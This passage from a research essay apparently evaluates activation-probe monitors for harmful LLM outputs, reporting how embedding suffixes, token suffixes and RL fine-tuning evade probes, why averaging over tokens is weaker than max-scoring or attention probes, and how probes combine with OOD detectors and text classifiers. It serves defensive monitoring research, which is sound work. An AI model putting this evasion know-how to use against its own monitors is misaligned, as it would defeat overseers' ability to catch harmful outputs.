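At the largest budget, the probes caught none of the 60 cases for either model. A control attack that ignored the probes scored about 0.85 for harmfulness, and the probes caught every case. Evading the probes therefore reduced the harmfulness score by only about 0.04 to 0.05. With shorter searches, the answers were either less harmful or caught more often.

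The weights added in training helped detection by contributing a signal along the direction that the probes read, and removing this signal lowered the probes' scores. In the smaller model, the signal still opposed the attack, but it was only 1% to 2% as large as the change that the attack caused in the same parts of the model. In the larger model, the strongest attack reduced the signal by about 65%. An attacker can thus sometimes overpower or suppress a signal built into the model for the probe.

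Each model size had only one training run, and no matching model was trained without the defence. The analysis therefore can't show that the defence created this signal, or how much longer it made the search. The 60 cases were 20 requests attacked from three starting points each, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate requests would. Nobody checked the automatic harmfulness scores by hand. The larger model resisted the attacks for longer, but two models are too few to show that size helps.

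*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports a similar failure in an even smaller model, with 135 million parameters. The researchers trained the model to keep the safety signal that their attack suppressed, attacking it again between rounds. After three rounds, the term in the training objective meant to protect the signal had barely changed, and the model complied with the attack more often than before. Results from such a small model may not apply to large ones, and three rounds is a short test.

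One hopeful result from the same work is that a monitor the researchers trained, rather than specified by hand, resisted an attack optimised against it. But in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the stronger monitors raised at most a negligible number of alarms on attacks that had not been adapted to them, so an attacker would have little reason to adapt.

Even a successful defence of this kind might not last, because it depends on one probe matching one set of weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that activation monitors are tied to a particular version of a model, and that earlier research had not systematically tested whether frozen probes still work after routine updates. A developer who updated the model after obfuscated adversarial training would have to check the probe again and perhaps repeat the training.

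### Which probes hold up better

Developers can also choose a probe that is harder to fool. Bailey and colleagues write in their ICLR 2026 abstract that their suggestions "alleviate, but not completely fix" the weakness. According to a third-party summary of the ICLR version, MLP probes that read generated tokens resisted token suffixes best. This fits the token-suffix results described earlier, but the same probes failed against embedding suffixes.

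How a probe combines its token scores can matter as much as how it computes them. *RL-Obfuscation* fine-tuned three models to give harmful answers while evading a fixed probe. The table shows the share of harmful prompts on which each model evaded the probe at a 1% false positive rate. Brackets show the average StrongREJECT score out of 5, which must be at least 2.5 for the evasion to count.

| Probe | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 2 7B |
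|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 75% (2.8) | 82% (3.1) | 59% (3.9) |
| Linear, highest-scoring token | 6% (4.8) | 4% (5.0) | 100% (1.0) |
| Attention | 1% (1.1) | 2% (4.5) | 2% (4.5) |

All three models learned to evade the probe that averaged its readings while still giving passable answers. None managed this with the other two probes. Llama 2 evaded one of these, the second probe, every time, but only by no longer giving useful harmful answers, so this doesn't count as a success.

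Low-scoring tokens can easily pull down a probe's average score. If 10 tokens in a 200-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14, while the highest score is still 0.9. To get past a probe that uses the highest score, the attacker has to keep every token below the threshold. The suffix in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* lowered the average this way, by adding low-scoring tokens to the prompt.

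Using the highest token score causes more false alarms, especially in long answers. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A 200-token answer would then cause a false alarm about 2% of the time, and a 2,000-token answer about 18% of the time. The developer would have to raise the threshold, which would make it easier for harmful tokens to stay below it. Attention probes and running averages over a few tokens are compromises between using the highest score and averaging over all tokens.

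Using the highest score is not enough to make a probe robust. The monitors in Bailey and colleagues' SQL experiments took the highest score over the tokens of the answer, then averaged over layers, and embedding suffixes still lowered their recall almost to zero. Bailey and colleagues used the monitor's gradients directly and left the model's weights unchanged, whereas *RL-Obfuscation* changed the weights using only a reward for evading the probe, without its gradients. The tasks and models differed too, but the simplest explanation is that using the highest score makes an evasive pattern harder to find by trial and error without removing it.

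This is still useful against outsiders, who have to search by trial and error. But the evidence is indirect, because *RL-Obfuscation* assumes an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and someone who can only send prompts has much less control over its activations. Fine-tuning can produce changes that no prompt could, so a probe that survives it may hold up even better against prompts. But a search over prompts might exploit weaknesses that fine-tuning did not expose.

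To test whether a hardened probe resists obfuscation, researchers have to attack it again with knowledge of how it works. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) therefore runs its jailbreaks in two forms. In the non-adaptive form, the attacker keeps prompts that get a harmful answer from the unmonitored model. In the adaptive form, the only one that tests resistance to obfuscation, the attacker can also query the monitor or a stand-in for it, and is rewarded for evading it.

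### Adding a detector for unusual activations

Pairing a probe with an OOD detector should make attacks harder, but how much harder depends on whether the probe reads the prompt or the answer. An attack on the detector alone can also fool a probe that reads the prompt, as the transfer results showed. Transfer to probes that read the answer was weaker, so an attacker would usually have to target both the probe and the detector explicitly.

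Fooling a mixture takes extra work, but Bailey and colleagues' backdoored model evaded both kinds of monitor, and an attacker with white-box access can add a term to the objective for each one. A mixture therefore mainly protects against attackers who know about only one of the monitors, or who can't search well enough to fool both.

A detector also has to handle harmless but unusual text. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a detector that learns from trusted examples how a model's activations normally relate to its output, and flags departures from that pattern. The researchers expected it to ignore the names of people in the prompts, but it did significantly worse when the names varied at random. Chat traffic varies in far more ways, including rare languages and odd formatting.

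If the detector produces many false alarms, its threshold has to be so high that it catches few attacks. It also uses up part of the false-alarm allowance available for the probe and the text classifier. The developer could avoid this by letting the detector trigger escalation to the text classifier but not block anything by itself. A false alarm would then lead to only one run of the text classifier, and an attacker who had evaded only the probe would still have to get past that classifier. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement.

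### What a partly hardened probe is worth beside a text classifier

A probe that some attacks evade can still be useful alongside a text classifier. Suppose a text classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers from the 3-billion-parameter model in the September analysis, its misses are independent of the probes', and either layer can block an answer. The probes catch 62% of the answers from the shortest search, so about 1.9% would get past both layers. The search that was four times as long would get 4.3% past both, and the longest would get 5% past, the same as with no probe.

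The hardening in this example only delays the attacker, and how much the delay matters depends on what each attempt requires or risks. Someone with the model's weights can search in private using a few GPU hours, while someone using a commercial service has to make every attempt where the developer can see it. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the developer to close the account. An attacker who needs 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of being caught. If hardening multiplied the number of attempts by 60, as it did the search time in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the attacker would almost certainly be caught. But that experiment used embedding suffixes, and nobody has shown that the same factor applies to text attacks.

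The probe makes the attacker try more often, and the text classifier helps make these extra attempts risky, because a failed attack often produces plainly harmful text that the classifier can flag. A joint pass rate measured on finished attacks would miss this benefit of pairing the two.

Hardening matters more in a cascade, where the probe decides whether the text classifier runs. Suppose an attack always pushes the probe's score below the escalation threshold. At the jailbreak rates Bailey and colleagues report, 95 of 100 attempts would then get a harmful answer through without the extra training, and 35 would with it. If the classifier checked every exchange and caught 95% of harmful answers, these figures would fall to about 5 and 2. Running the classifier every time would therefore protect the ordinary model better than the extra training protects the cascade, with about 5 harmful answers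 getting through rather than 35.

Training against obfuscation also doesn't help with requests the probe already recognised poorly. The frozen probe keeps the boundary it learned from its original examples, and the model learns to stay readable only on the kinds of harmful request that developers include in training. An attacker who finds it harder to reshape the activations of a blunt request might switch to softer wording, which Karne found both probes and text classifiers often miss. If a developer hardens a probe using only blunt requests, its measured robustness could therefore improve while the attacks that still succeed become more likely to get past the text classifier too.
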